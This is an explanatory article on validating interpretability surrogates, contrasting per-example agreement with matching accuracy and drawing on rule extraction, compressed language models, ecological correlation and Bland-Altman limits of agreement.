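# Validating interpretability surrogates: per-example agreement versus matching accuracy

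## What is an interpretability surrogate, and what would it mean to validate one?

An interpretability surrogate is a model that researchers study to learn about another model, the target. They use surrogates because many targets are hard to study directly. A large neural network has millions or billions of numerical parameters that mean little individually, and the companies behind the most widely used language models keep their models' parameters private. A surrogate is simpler than the target or easier to access. Researchers find a rule or mechanism inside the surrogate and conclude that the target has the same one.

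Validating a surrogate means giving evidence for that conclusion. One kind of evidence is an aggregate match, in which the two models have similar summary figures. For example, the target might get 91% of a test set right and the surrogate 88%. Another kind is per-example agreement, measured by giving each input to both models and counting how often their outputs are the same. An aggregate match is easier to check, since anyone can compare published accuracies without running either model, but researchers disagree about how much it proves.

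### Kinds of surrogate

A global surrogate imitates the target over its whole range of inputs. The classic example is TREPAN, an algorithm that Craven and Shavlik presented in the mid-1990s in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. It fits a decision tree, a flow chart of simple tests, to a neural network's outputs. One of their networks predicted the party of US Congress members from 15 features of their voting records. The trees fitted to it had about eleven branching points on average, few enough to read on one page.

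A local surrogate imitates the target only near one input. *LIMEtree* (2020) builds such surrogates for Inception v3, a network that names the object in a photograph. For each of 100 photographs, the paper fits a small tree to the network's outputs on versions of the picture with different patches hidden. Each tree therefore describes the network's behaviour only on variants of one photograph.

Distillation trains a smaller network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student runs faster and needs less memory, but it may be no easier to interpret. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, a philosophical study of very simple surrogates, Páez mentions that Xu and colleagues compressed a deep network into a shallow one that was still a black box.

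A circuit is a subset of the target network's own components, with the connections among them, that carries out a specific computation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) mentions work by Marks and colleagues, who studied the circuits behind subject-verb agreement, which makes a language model write "the keys are" instead of "the keys is". A common test of a circuit is to disable everything outside it and check whether the output is preserved.

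Even a surrogate that is a piece of the target needs validation, because a network with most of its parts switched off can behave differently from the intact one. Some methods depart further from the target. Circuit Tracer, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes, first replaces some of the target's layers with a more readable approximation and then looks for circuits in this replacement model. Since the new layers only approximate the old ones, a circuit found there may cover only part of the target's mechanism.

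A surrogate is least closely tied to its target when an open model stands in for a closed one. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) point out in *Surrogate Fidelity* that the interfaces to most widely deployed language models expose, at best, the probabilities of a few likely next words, which is too little for anyone outside the company to trace a circuit. Academic groups therefore study small open models and hope that the findings carry over. One pair in that paper is an open Llama model with eight billion parameters and OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, which answered the same yes-or-no questions. Nobody trained the Llama model to match GPT-4o's answers, as one would train a tree or a student to match its target, so any resemblance between them has to be tested.

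### Right, faithful, or alike inside

A surrogate's accuracy is easy to confuse with its fidelity. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model's answer matches the true label, and both the target and the surrogate have one. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the target's, whether or not the target is right.

A surrogate that corrects one of the target's mistakes gains accuracy but loses fidelity. Someone who wants to know why a network wrongly turned down a loan applicant needs a surrogate that also turns the applicant down. People often use explanations to debug, so *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for extracting lists of rules from networks, also reports fidelity on only the test cases the network got wrong.

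Validating a surrogate can also mean checking whether it works in the same way as the target. Chlenski and colleagues score this separately from agreement on outputs, because two models can produce the same output in different ways.

### The basic formulas

Write $f$ for the target, $g$ for the surrogate and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ for the inputs in the test set. When the outputs are labels, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two labels are equal:

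$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i) = g(x_i)\right]$$

The term in the sum is 1 when the labels coincide and 0 otherwise. The true label appears nowhere. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, define this quantity and put next to it a second one, "performance degradation":

$$D = \frac{2(P_f - P_g)}{P_f + P_g}$$

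Here $P_f$ and $P_g$ are the accuracies of the target and the surrogate. This is a purely aggregate match because it depends only on these two accuracies, not on which inputs each model got right.

When the outputs are numbers, exact equality is too much to ask, and the simplest measure is the mean squared difference:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\right)^2$$

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) gives an example from the fuel economy of cars. The network's predictions had a mean squared error of 13.77 against the real values, while the tree extracted from the network had a mean squared difference of 2.37 from the network. Taking square roots, the network typically missed the real figure by about 3.7 miles per gallon and the tree typically missed the network by about 1.5. Whether 1.5 is small depends on how much the network's predictions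 vary from car to car, and R-squared builds that in:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\left(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_{i}\left(f(x_i) - \bar{f}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{f}$ is the average of the target's outputs. A surrogate that reproduces every output scores 1. One that always returns the target's average scores 0, and a worse one goes negative. (Chlenski and colleagues use a squared correlation, which has a similar symbol but forgives a constant offset or a change of scale.)

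A surrogate with a high R-squared can still differ noticeably from the model it describes. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula matched the network with an R-squared of 0.92, which leaves a typical gap of more than a quarter of the standard deviation of the network's predictions. Against the true costs, the network's R-squared was 0.87 and the formula's was 0.67, which is worse than the 0.78 of an ordinary linear regression that Eshbaugh fitted directly to the data. The formula described the network fairly faithfully but was a poor guide to insurance costs. That may not matter to someone who wants to understand the network, but it should matter to someone who hopes to learn from it what drives the costs.

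All these formulas average over a finite set of inputs, and in most cases there is no alternative. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes an exception. Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to turn a random forest, a model that pools the votes of many decision trees, into a single tree that gives the same output on every possible input, so that surrogate needs no test set. But they also proved that deciding whether a given tree matches a given ensemble of trees on every input is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

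### From rule extraction to current practice

Scoring a surrogate against the target's outputs comes from work on extracting rules from neural networks, which began in the late 1980s. According to *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a 1995 taxonomy known as ADT, after its authors' initials, classified these methods. One of its criteria was the quality of the extracted rules, which included accuracy and fidelity as separate items, along with consistency and comprehensibility.

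Craven and Shavlik's approach made the separation natural because it treated extraction as learning the network's own function, with the network's outputs as the correct answers. TREPAN first relabels the training examples with those outputs. At each branching point, it generates more examples that would reach that point, labels them with the network, and picks a test that separates the labels well, using at least 1,000 examples for each choice. It then expands the branch with the largest product of two estimates: the share of inputs that reach the branch and the rate at which the tree disagrees with the network there.

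They then measured accuracy and fidelity side by side, on test examples that they had kept out of training:

| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity of tree to network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA sites where the reading of a gene starts) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

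Craven and Shavlik concluded that the trees were close approximations to their networks. This overstates the match for promoters, where the tree and the network disagreed on 14.3% of examples and the tree matched the truth more often than it matched the network. The accuracies alone don't show this. The tree is 2.7 points less accurate than its network on the heart data and 3.0 points less accurate on the promoter data. The performance degradation measure of Munoz and colleagues is also nearly the same for both, at 0.032 and 0.034. Yet the rate of disagreement is more than twice as high for promoters.

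Thirty years later, comparing outputs is still the main way to evaluate a surrogate, at least among researchers who propose new measures. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of automatic measures of explanation quality, read 866 papers in full and kept 362 that introduced a measure or a variant of one. They sorted the measures into 41 groups. The group that compares a surrogate's outputs with the target's, which they call output faithfulness, has 34 papers behind it. The group that compares how the two models justify their outputs has three. These are counts of proposals, so they are only indirect evidence of what practitioners do. (The review uses "fidelity" for a wider ideal, that an explanation should reflect the model's true reasoning, and readers who move between papers have to watch for this.)

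Dembinsky and colleagues found few measures with a clear threshold for a good score, and no generally accepted way to quantify fidelity. They also warn that evaluation can be circular, because designers often build a surrogate by maximising the same score they later report as evidence of its quality. TREPAN grows its trees by this kind of rule, so it matters that Craven and Shavlik used separate test examples.

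### What an overseer does with a surrogate

No threshold could suit every purpose. Suppose a bank uses a model to screen outgoing payments and hold back suspicious ones, and an overseer, the person who is responsible for the model's behavior, has a readable surrogate of it.

The overseer may want to predict what the target will do with a particular payment. The surrogate then has to agree with the target on payments of that sort, and its average agreement over all payments is only a rough guide. Or the overseer may read the surrogate to look for a dangerous rule, such as one that lets every payment from a certain branch pass unchecked. If the rule affects one payment in 10,000, a surrogate that lacks it can still agree with the target 99.99% of the time. The surrogate can also contain a rule that the target does not follow. A third use is to estimate a rate, such as the share of payments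 that the target will hold next month, so that the bank can hire enough people to review them. If both models hold 2% of payments, the estimate is correct even when they hold different ones.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this dependence on use in general terms. It treats every explanation of a network, including a circuit, as a surrogate used to answer a chosen set of questions about that network. Researchers must state the questions, the forms of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. Once they have made these choices, which surrogate performs best is a matter of fact. The choices themselves remain open. The paper acknowledges that its framework cannot stop researchers from choosing questions that favour an explanation they prefer, and says only that they should report their choice.

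That leaves room for disagreement about what to demand of a surrogate. Páez holds that the relation between a simple surrogate and its target depends on the purpose and the people involved. A tree that performs worse than its target may still help a lay user grasp roughly what the target can and cannot do. A realist about mechanisms, who believes that the network runs one particular algorithm and wants to find it, would not be satisfied even if the surrogate matched the network's output on every test input. The dispute over aggregate figures falls between these positions. These figures are easy to compute, require no new runs of the target, and may be the relevant evidence for an overseer who only needs a rate. But two models with similar accuracies may get different inputs wrong, and an overseer deciding on a particular payment needs to know which inputs each model gets wrong.

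## How can two models have the same accuracy and still give different answers?

Two students who both score 90 out of 100 on a true-or-false exam may have missed the same ten questions or completely different ones. In the second case, they gave different answers to 20 questions.

### What two accuracies allow

Suppose that a task has two possible answers, the target has accuracy $p$ and the surrogate has accuracy $q$. Every input falls into one of four cells:

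| | Surrogate right | Surrogate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target right | $a$ | $p-a$ | $p$ |
| Target wrong | $q-a$ | $1-p-q+a$ | $1-p$ |
| Total | $q$ | $1-q$ | $1$ |

Here $a$ is the share of inputs that both models get right. When only one wrong answer is available, two models that are both wrong have given the same answer. The per-example agreement $A$ is therefore the sum of the top left and bottom right cells:

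$$A = a + (1-p-q+a) = 1-p-q+2a$$

The accuracies fix everything in this formula except $a$. Since no cell can be negative, $a$ is at most the smaller of $p$ and $q$, and at least $p+q-1$ or zero, whichever is larger. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, prove these limits on $a$ for language models and their compressed copies. Putting the two extremes into the formula for $A$ gives the limits on agreement:

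$$|p+q-1| \;\le\; A \;\le\; 1-|p-q|$$

Two models that are each 90% accurate on a binary task can agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of inputs. They agree on 80% if they share no errors and on 100% if they make exactly the same errors. If their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of inputs and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%, only two points above the minimum.

The range of possible agreement widens as accuracy falls towards 50%. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares image-recognition networks with human observers, notes that observers with 90% accuracy can reach only certain levels of agreement or disagreement. Two models with 60% accuracy can agree on anything from 20% to 100% of inputs. At 50% accuracy, they might disagree on every input, as *Smaller Models, Unexpected Costs* (2026) points out.

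When two models have different accuracies, the upper limit on their agreement also drops below 100%. A target at 91% accuracy and a surrogate at 88% must disagree on at least 3% of inputs and may disagree on as many as 21%. On Craven and Shavlik's promoter task, the accuracies of the network and the decision tree allowed any agreement from 78.2% to 97.0%. The measured agreement was 85.7%, only about five points above the 80.5% that independent errors would have produced. On the heart disease task, the tree reached 94.1%, compared with 71.9% for independent errors, so it had clearly picked up much more of its network's behaviour than the promoter tree had.

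When a task has three or more possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. The upper limit on agreement stays the same, but the lower limit becomes $p+q-1$ or zero, whichever is larger. Two models with 40% accuracy must agree on at least 20% of inputs when there are two possible answers, but may not agree on any when there are more. If their errors are independent, two models with 60% accuracy agree on 52% of inputs with two possible answers and about 41% with four, assuming the wrong answers are spread evenly.

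The table of right and wrong answers is then not enough to calculate agreement. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted the answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right when they compressed a language model. They left out changes from one wrong answer to another, which would have raised the count by 43% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, and by 19% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

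### Gains and losses that cancel

The target model's accuracy minus the surrogate's equals the share of inputs that only the target gets right minus the share that only the surrogate gets right. On a task with two possible answers, the models' disagreement rate is the sum of those shares. If the accuracies are equal, the shares are equal too, but they could both be 1%, for 2% disagreement, or both be 20%, for 40% disagreement.

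A compressed language model can have nearly the same accuracy as its original but get different questions right. Developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, usually by storing its parameters with fewer digits. Because the copy is made directly from the original's parameters, one would expect it to imitate the original better than a separately built surrogate does. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) gathered 1,707 comparisons from public records, each between a compressed model and its original on one test. The median difference in accuracy was 2.2 percentage points, but the median share of questions that only one of the two models got right was 12%.

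In 145 of these comparisons the two accuracies were identical, yet a median of 7.2% of questions changed between right and wrong. In the most extreme case, a test of 198 questions, compression turned 34 right answers into wrong ones and 34 wrong answers into right ones. Singh cautions that exact ties are more likely to happen by chance on small tests, and that this case comes from an older and noisier group of models. The records show that equal scores and changed answers often occur together, but they don't establish how compression behaves on average, because they cover only models that somebody chose to submit or that one vendor tested.

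With better compression, the share of changed questions and the difference in accuracy fell by nearly the same factor, so the share remained about five times as large as the difference. Among older models that volunteers had compressed, the median share of changed questions was 13.7% and the median accuracy difference was 2.6 points. Among newer ones from a vendor, the medians were 4.8% and 0.9 points.

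Dutta and colleagues explain the balance between gains and losses by the margin between the probabilities that a model gives to its best and second-best options. Compression changes these probabilities slightly, which is enough to change an answer with a small margin, and answers with small margins are more often wrong. Wrong answers therefore change more often than right ones. This helps offset the fact that, on a question with four options, a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer has only one right option among the three it can change to. When they compressed a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters to four bits per parameter, 5.0% of its right answers on MMLU changed, against 13.2% of its wrong ones. Wrong answers that changed also became right somewhat more often than one time in three.

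If this explanation is correct, accuracy should stay stable after a small, unsystematic disturbance, so stable accuracy is weak evidence that the copy has kept the original's answers. Rewording the questions can have a similar effect on a single model. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 several versions of 511 factual questions and took its most frequent result (correct, incorrect or not attempted) for each question. Its accuracy was 52.7%, against 52.3% on the original wording, but the result differed for 16.5% of questions.

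A theorem seems to limit how long two accurate models can keep disagreeing. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) considers models that output probabilities. If two of them differ substantially on a sizeable share of inputs, the true outcomes for those inputs show that at least one model is wrong, and correcting it makes it more accurate. Repeating this produces two better models that nearly agree on almost all inputs. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) shows that if the models differ by more than $\epsilon$ on more than a share $\alpha$ of inputs, a correction lowers the corrected model's mean squared error by at least $\alpha\epsilon^2/16$.

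So two equally accurate models cannot disagree substantially if neither has room for improvement. This is little help in validating a surrogate, because the procedure changes both models to fit the outcomes better, while someone studying a target model wants to understand it as it is, including its mistakes.

### Averages of scores

Cancellation also affects models that output numbers. If a target $f$ and a surrogate $g$ have average scores $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ on the test inputs, then

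$$|\bar f-\bar g| \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|$$

The left side is the difference between the two average scores, and the right side is the average size of the difference on each input. Positive and negative differences offset each other on the left but add up on the right, so the two sides are equal only if the surrogate doesn't score higher than the target on some inputs and lower on others.

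A model and its surrogate might both rate payments for suspicion from 0 to 100. If the surrogate's rating is 20 points higher than the model's on half of the payments and 20 points lower on the other half, their average ratings are the same even though they differ by 20 points on every payment.

Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts text, can stay the same even when the model's individual predictions change. Researchers calculate it from the average log probability that the model gave to the words that actually came next. On a set of Wikipedia articles, Dutta and colleagues found that compression seemed to raise these log probabilities for some words and lower them for others, roughly symmetrically. Symmetric noise of any size leaves the average unchanged, but the model's writing gets worse as the noise grows. They present added noise as an analogy for compression,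 not as an exact description.

### Why correlated accuracies add little

If a surrogate's accuracy correlates with the target's across several tasks, that looks like better evidence that the two models work alike than a single pair of matching accuracies.

If a surrogate exactly matches the target's accuracy on each of five two-answer tasks with the same number of inputs, the correlation between their accuracies is 1, the highest possible value.

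| Accuracy of both models | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 52% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% |
| 95% | 90% | 90.5% |

The correlation is the same whether agreement follows the middle column, the right column or is 100% throughout. (Agreement is high in the bottom rows mainly because both models are nearly always right, which is one reason to correct it for chance.)

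One can also correlate the two models' scores on individual inputs, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0. If their errors are independent, this correlation is only 0.10 across all the inputs of the five tasks. It comes entirely from differences in difficulty between tasks, since the correlation within each task is zero. If the models never made an error on the same input, the correlation across all inputs would be −0.27, while the correlation between their task accuracies would still be 1.

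Sociologists have known about this problem since 1950, when Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to compare correlations across groups with correlations across individuals. Across nine regions, the percentage of residents who were Black and the percentage who were illiterate had a correlation of 0.946. Across individuals, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203.

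Regions with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.619), yet foreign-born individuals were slightly more likely to be illiterate (+0.118). Immigrants had tended to settle where the native-born population was more literate. Anyone who used the regional figures to infer how birthplace and illiteracy were related among individuals would have got the direction wrong.

Robinson's explanation applies to models. A region's percentages come from the totals at the edges of a table like the one above, and many different sets of inner cells fit the same totals. For models, each task corresponds to a region, each model's accuracy on that task is a total, and the share of inputs that both models get right is an inner cell. Robinson also showed why correlations usually rise when small areas are merged into large ones. The correlation between race and illiteracy was 0.773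 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the nine regions. Similarly, combining many small tasks into a few broad benchmarks will often raise the correlation between two models' accuracies, even though neither model has changed.

Other groupings have the same flaw. Two models that both improve during training will have correlated accuracies over their checkpoints, the copies saved at successive stages of training, even if they learn to answer different questions first. A correlation over a collection of models mostly reflects that some are better than others. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested how well models could read the direction of symbols on eye charts. Over eight combinations of model and setting, accuracy correlated at 0.998 with how often a combination gave the majority answer. The accuracies ranged from about 43% to 97%, and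 such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to obtain. The models agreed only modestly on individual symbols. The correlation could help someone rank the models without an answer key, but not guess which symbols two models read differently.

Accuracies for separate tasks are still more useful than one overall figure. Political scientists face a similar problem when they know only vote totals and population totals and have to infer the inner cells of the table. One of their techniques, which Duncan and Davis published in 1953, is to calculate the limits on those cells separately for each area. King reports in *Geography, Statistics, and Ecological Inference* that these limits sometimes add an enormous amount of information and sometimes very little.

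Comparing accuracy on each task separately can expose a poor surrogate with almost no extra work. Suppose the target scores 90% on one task and 60% on another of the same size, while the surrogate scores 60% and 90%. Both have an overall accuracy of 75%, which allows agreement anywhere from 50% to 100%. The separate accuracies limit agreement to between 50% and 70% on each task, which rules out a close match. The breakdown can't confirm that a surrogate is good, though, because splitting up the inputs doesn't raise the lower limit on agreement as long as the two models' accuracies add up to at least 100% on every task.

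### Close agreement without the target's advantage

A surrogate can agree closely with its target and still lose the target's accuracy advantage over a simpler model. On a two-answer task, if the target has accuracy $p$ and the two models agree on a share $A$ of inputs, the surrogate's accuracy lies between $|p+A-1|$ and $1-|p-A|$. If the target is 90% accurate and agreement is 95%, the surrogate's accuracy can be anywhere from 85% to 95%. If a simple model trained directly on the data reaches 87%, the surrogate may be no more accurate than that model, even though the target is three points better.

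Eshbaugh looked for this effect in models that predict numbers, comparing a network, a fitted formula and a direct regression on three datasets. The insurance formula is the clearest example. It had a fidelity of 0.92, but its R-squared against the true costs was 0.11 lower than the regression's, while the network's was 0.09 higher than the regression's.

Eshbaugh's explanation is that the network did better because of the non-linear part of its behaviour, which a linear formula leaves out. That explains why the formula did worse than the network, but not why it also did worse than the regression. If the network had learned the true average cost for every kind of customer, then with enough data the linear formula that best fits the network would also be the one that best fits the costs. The formula probably did worse than the regression because it copied systematic errors in the network,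 or because of chance in a small test set. Eshbaugh gives no margin of error for the insurance figures. The paper also describes high-fidelity surrogates doing worse than a direct regression in "several cases", but reports numbers only for this one.

An artificial dataset served as a check, with values that followed the curve $y = x\sin(x)$ for $x$ between −4 and 4, plus random noise. This curve is symmetric around zero, so a straight line is useless for predicting it. The network reached an R-squared of 0.98, while the regression and the surrogate both scored about −0.01. Fidelity was also −0.01, so in this case it clearly revealed the surrogate's failure.

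The third dataset contained house prices in California. Eshbaugh trained the network on the middle 80% of homes by income and then tested both models on that range and on the two ends. The errors here are root mean squared errors, so lower is better:

| Homes | Fidelity (R-squared) | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
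| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was nearly the same for the middle and the highest incomes, but the surrogate predicted prices much worse than the network in the middle and better than the network at the top. The network had seen no high-income homes in training and predicted their prices poorly, so there the surrogate's departures from it were, on balance, improvements. For the lowest incomes fidelity was far lower, yet the surrogate's error was closer to the network's than it was in the middle range. (Equal R-squared values need not mean equal distances in price, because the spread of the network's outputs can differ between groups.)

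A network may predict better than a regression because of the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate fails to reproduce. A fidelity of 0.92, as in the insurance case, does not show how much that part contributes.

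## What did clinical measurement learn about correlation and agreement?

Medical researchers have long used correlation to judge whether two measuring instruments agree, and the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman repeatedly explained why this is a mistake. Researchers can make the same mistake with a target and its surrogate when both output numbers, by correlating the two sets of outputs input by input. This does use each input separately, unlike a comparison of averages.

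### Can a new instrument replace an old one?

Doctors often cannot directly measure what they want to know. For example, they measure the amount of blood a heart pumps with each beat indirectly, and nobody knows the true value for a given patient. Researchers can therefore only compare a new method with an established one, which has errors of its own. In *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, Bland and Altman (1986) ask whether the two methods agree well enough for the new one to replace the old.

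The statisticians Bland and Altman recall in *Agreed Statistics* that they each ran into the problem around 1978. A cardiologist showed Bland a study that had taken several pairs of readings, by two methods, from each of 20 patients. The readings correlated significantly in only one patient, and the study concluded that the methods disagreed. But if a patient's heart pumps the same amount each time, the readings vary only through measurement error, and the errors of two separate methods should not correlate. We would therefore expect one significant correlation in 20 by chance, however well the methods agreed.

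They published their alternative in a statistics journal in 1983, but medical researchers "just carried on correlating". So they published a version for doctors in the *Lancet* in 1986. By August 2011, the *Lancet* paper had more than 18,000 citations.

Its main example uses two meters that measure how fast a person can breathe out, a full-size one and a mini version. Bland tested 17 colleagues and relatives twice on each meter. The first readings from the two meters had a correlation of 0.94, which most researchers would have taken as good news. Yet one person scored 178 litres per minute on the large meter and 259 on the mini one. (Bland chose people with a wide range of lung function to illustrate the statistics, and the paper warns that the data are no evidence about these meters.)

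### Why a high correlation misleads

A correlation of 1 means that the paired readings from two instruments lie on a rising straight line, but the instruments agree only if that line is the one where both readings are equal. If one instrument always reads twice as high as the other, or always 50 units higher, the correlation is still 1. *Applying the Right Statistics* (Bland and Altman, 2003) describes a comparison of two ways of scanning bone density in which the correlation was 0.98, although one method tended to read higher than the other.

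Correlation also depends on who is in the sample. It was 0.94 for the whole group, but 0.88 among the 13 people who scored below 500 on the large meter and 0.90 among the four who scored above 500. If correlation measured agreement, the meters would agree less well on both low and high scores than on all scores together, which Bland and Altman call absurd.

Simulated data in the 2003 paper show this more clearly. Bland and Altman generated 100 true values and added random error to each one twice, to imitate two instruments. The correlation was 0.86 overall, but 0.60 among the lower true values and 0.62 among the higher ones. The errors had the same distribution throughout. If each reading is a true value plus an independent error, and both instruments have errors of the same size, the expected correlation is

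$$r = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{true}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{true}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ stands for variance. A more varied sample raises $r$ without making either instrument more precise.

The same can happen with surrogates. If half the payments in a bank's test set are obviously legitimate and the other half obviously fraudulent, any two models that can tell them apart will have highly correlated scores, even if they would differ on every borderline payment.

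A small p-value for the correlation doesn't show agreement, because it is only evidence that the two sets of readings are related. Bland and Altman point out that it would be amazing if two methods designed to measure the same quantity were unrelated. A surrogate trained to imitate its target should pass that test easily.

### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman's own method starts from the differences. For each person or input, subtract one reading from the other. The mean of these differences, $\bar{d}$, is the bias, and their standard deviation, $s$, measures how much the differences vary. If the differences roughly follow a normal distribution, about 95% of them should lie between the limits of agreement:

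$$\bar{d} - 1.96\,s \quad \text{and} \quad \bar{d} + 1.96\,s$$

The 1986 paper rounds 1.96 to 2, so its limits lie two standard deviations either side of the bias. For the large meter minus the mini one, the bias was −2.1 litres per minute and the standard deviation was 38.8, which gave limits of −79.7 and 75.5. The bias is negligible, but for an individual patient the mini meter could read 80 litres per minute higher or 76 lower than the large one. Bland and Altman judged this unacceptable for clinical use.

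With only 17 people, the limits are uncertain. Each has a standard error of about $\sqrt{3s^2/n}$, which gives a 95% confidence interval of −114 to −45 for the lower limit and 41 to 110 for the upper one. Even limits of −45 and 41, the most favourable values in these intervals, would leave large discrepancies.

In another example, Bland and Altman judged that a device that measures blood oxygen through the skin could replace the established monitor. The limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points. The device's bias of 0.42 points was statistically clear but too small to matter clinically. How wide the limits can be is a medical judgement, and Bland and Altman want researchers to make it before they see the data.

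The calculation assumes that the bias and the spread are the same for small and large readings. To check this, one plots each difference against the average of the two readings and looks for a slope or a funnel shape. Often the differences grow in proportion to the size of the reading. Taking logarithms first then helps, and converting the limits back turns them into ratios. In one comparison of two ultrasound measurements of the heart, the limits came out as 0.80 and 1.27, so one reading could be 20% lower or 27% higher than the other. (The *Lancet* misprinted the logarithms in this example because the authors had mixed up natural logs and logs to base 10.)

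*Comparing methods of measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1995) showed that plotting the differences between two methods against the standard method always appears to reveal a trend, even when there is none. When the standard method happens to read too high, the same error raises the value on the horizontal axis and lowers the difference (new minus standard). Many researchers want to use this plot instead of plotting the differences against the average of the two methods.

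### A worked example with log-odds

Suppose that the bank's target model gives each payment a probability $p$ of being fraudulent. The log-odds are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. They are 0 when the probability is 50%, about 2 when it is 88% and about −2 when it is 12%. Here are invented log-odds from a target and a surrogate for ten payments:

| Payment | Target | Surrogate | Surrogate minus target | Average |
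|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4.0 | −3.5 | 0.5 | −3.75 |
| B | −3.1 | −1.9 | 1.2 | −2.50 |
| C | −2.4 | −2.2 | 0.2 | −2.30 |
| D | −1.5 | −0.1 | 1.4 | −0.80 |
| E | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.60 |
| F | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.30 |
| G | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| H | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.90 |
| I | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| J | 3.7 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 4.20 |

The correlation is 0.98. The differences show no clear trend as the average rises, so the simple calculation of the limits of agreement is adequate. With a bias of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.51, the limits are about −0.2 and 1.8.

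Log-odds are logarithms, so exponentiating the limits gives ratios of odds. For most payments, the surrogate's odds of fraud should be between 0.8 and 6 times the target's. When the target puts the probability of fraud at 50%, the surrogate's estimate may be anywhere from 45% to 86%.

If the bank holds every payment with log-odds above 0, it holds four payments (G to J) under the target and the same four plus F under the surrogate. Subtracting 0.8 from all the surrogate's log-odds removes the bias. The bank then holds four payments under either model, but the surrogate's four include F instead of G. In this example, the correction makes the flag rates match exactly but lowers per-example agreement from 90% to 80%.

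Surrogates differ from medical instruments because the target's output is the standard by definition. If the target always gives the same output for the same input, it has no measurement error to create the false trend that Bland and Altman warned about, so it is reasonable to plot the differences against the target's output.

*Bias in Bland-Altman but not Regression Validity Analyses* (Hopkins, 2004) argues that a Bland-Altman plot shows a bias that isn't there when researchers have calibrated one instrument against the other. Training a surrogate on the target's outputs is this kind of calibration. A least-squares fit produces outputs that vary less than the target's, so the surrogate tends to score too low where the target scores high and too high where the target scores low. At an R-squared of 0.65, surrogate minus target falls by about 0.24 for each unit that their average rises.

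Hopkins prefers regression, which would find no bias here because the target's average output for any given surrogate score equals that score. Regression is the right analysis for someone who sees only the surrogate's score and wants to predict the target's. But an overseer concerned with the payments that the target rates most suspicious would find that the surrogate scores them too low, so for that purpose the slope in the plot reflects a real fault in the surrogate.

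### Outputs that the method does not suit

Limits of agreement make no sense for class labels, where the share of matching labels is the figure to use.

Limits of agreement work poorly for probabilities, which can't go below 0 or above 1. Two models that both give probabilities near 0 can't differ by much, so a single pair of limits will be too wide there and too narrow around 50%. Log-odds have no bounds, but they exaggerate differences at the extremes. Probabilities of 99.99% and 99.9999% differ by 4.6 in log-odds, though few people would treat them differently.

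Other outputs are zero for most inputs and occasionally large, so most differences are tiny, a few are huge, and their distribution is far from normal. Bland and Altman later described a version of the limits of agreement that doesn't assume a normal distribution. One simple version reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the observed differences. Either way, the limits leave out the most extreme 5% of differences, and a rare but dangerous rule in the target might affect only the inputs that produce them.

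### Repeatability

An instrument that gives different readings for the same patient cannot agree closely with any other instrument. Bland and Altman measure this variation by applying the same analysis to repeated readings from the same meter. They double the standard deviation of the differences between first and second readings to get the repeatability coefficient, which was 43.2 litres per minute for the large meter and 56.4 for the mini meter. About 95% of pairs of repeated readings should differ by less than this coefficient.

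If noise were the only cause of disagreement between the meters, the differences between single readings on the two would have a variance of $(21.6^2 + 28.2^2)/2$, or about 631, and the limits of agreement would be roughly ±50 around the bias. The actual limits were about ±78. Noise therefore explains about two fifths of the variance, and the rest presumably arises because the meters respond differently to particular people.

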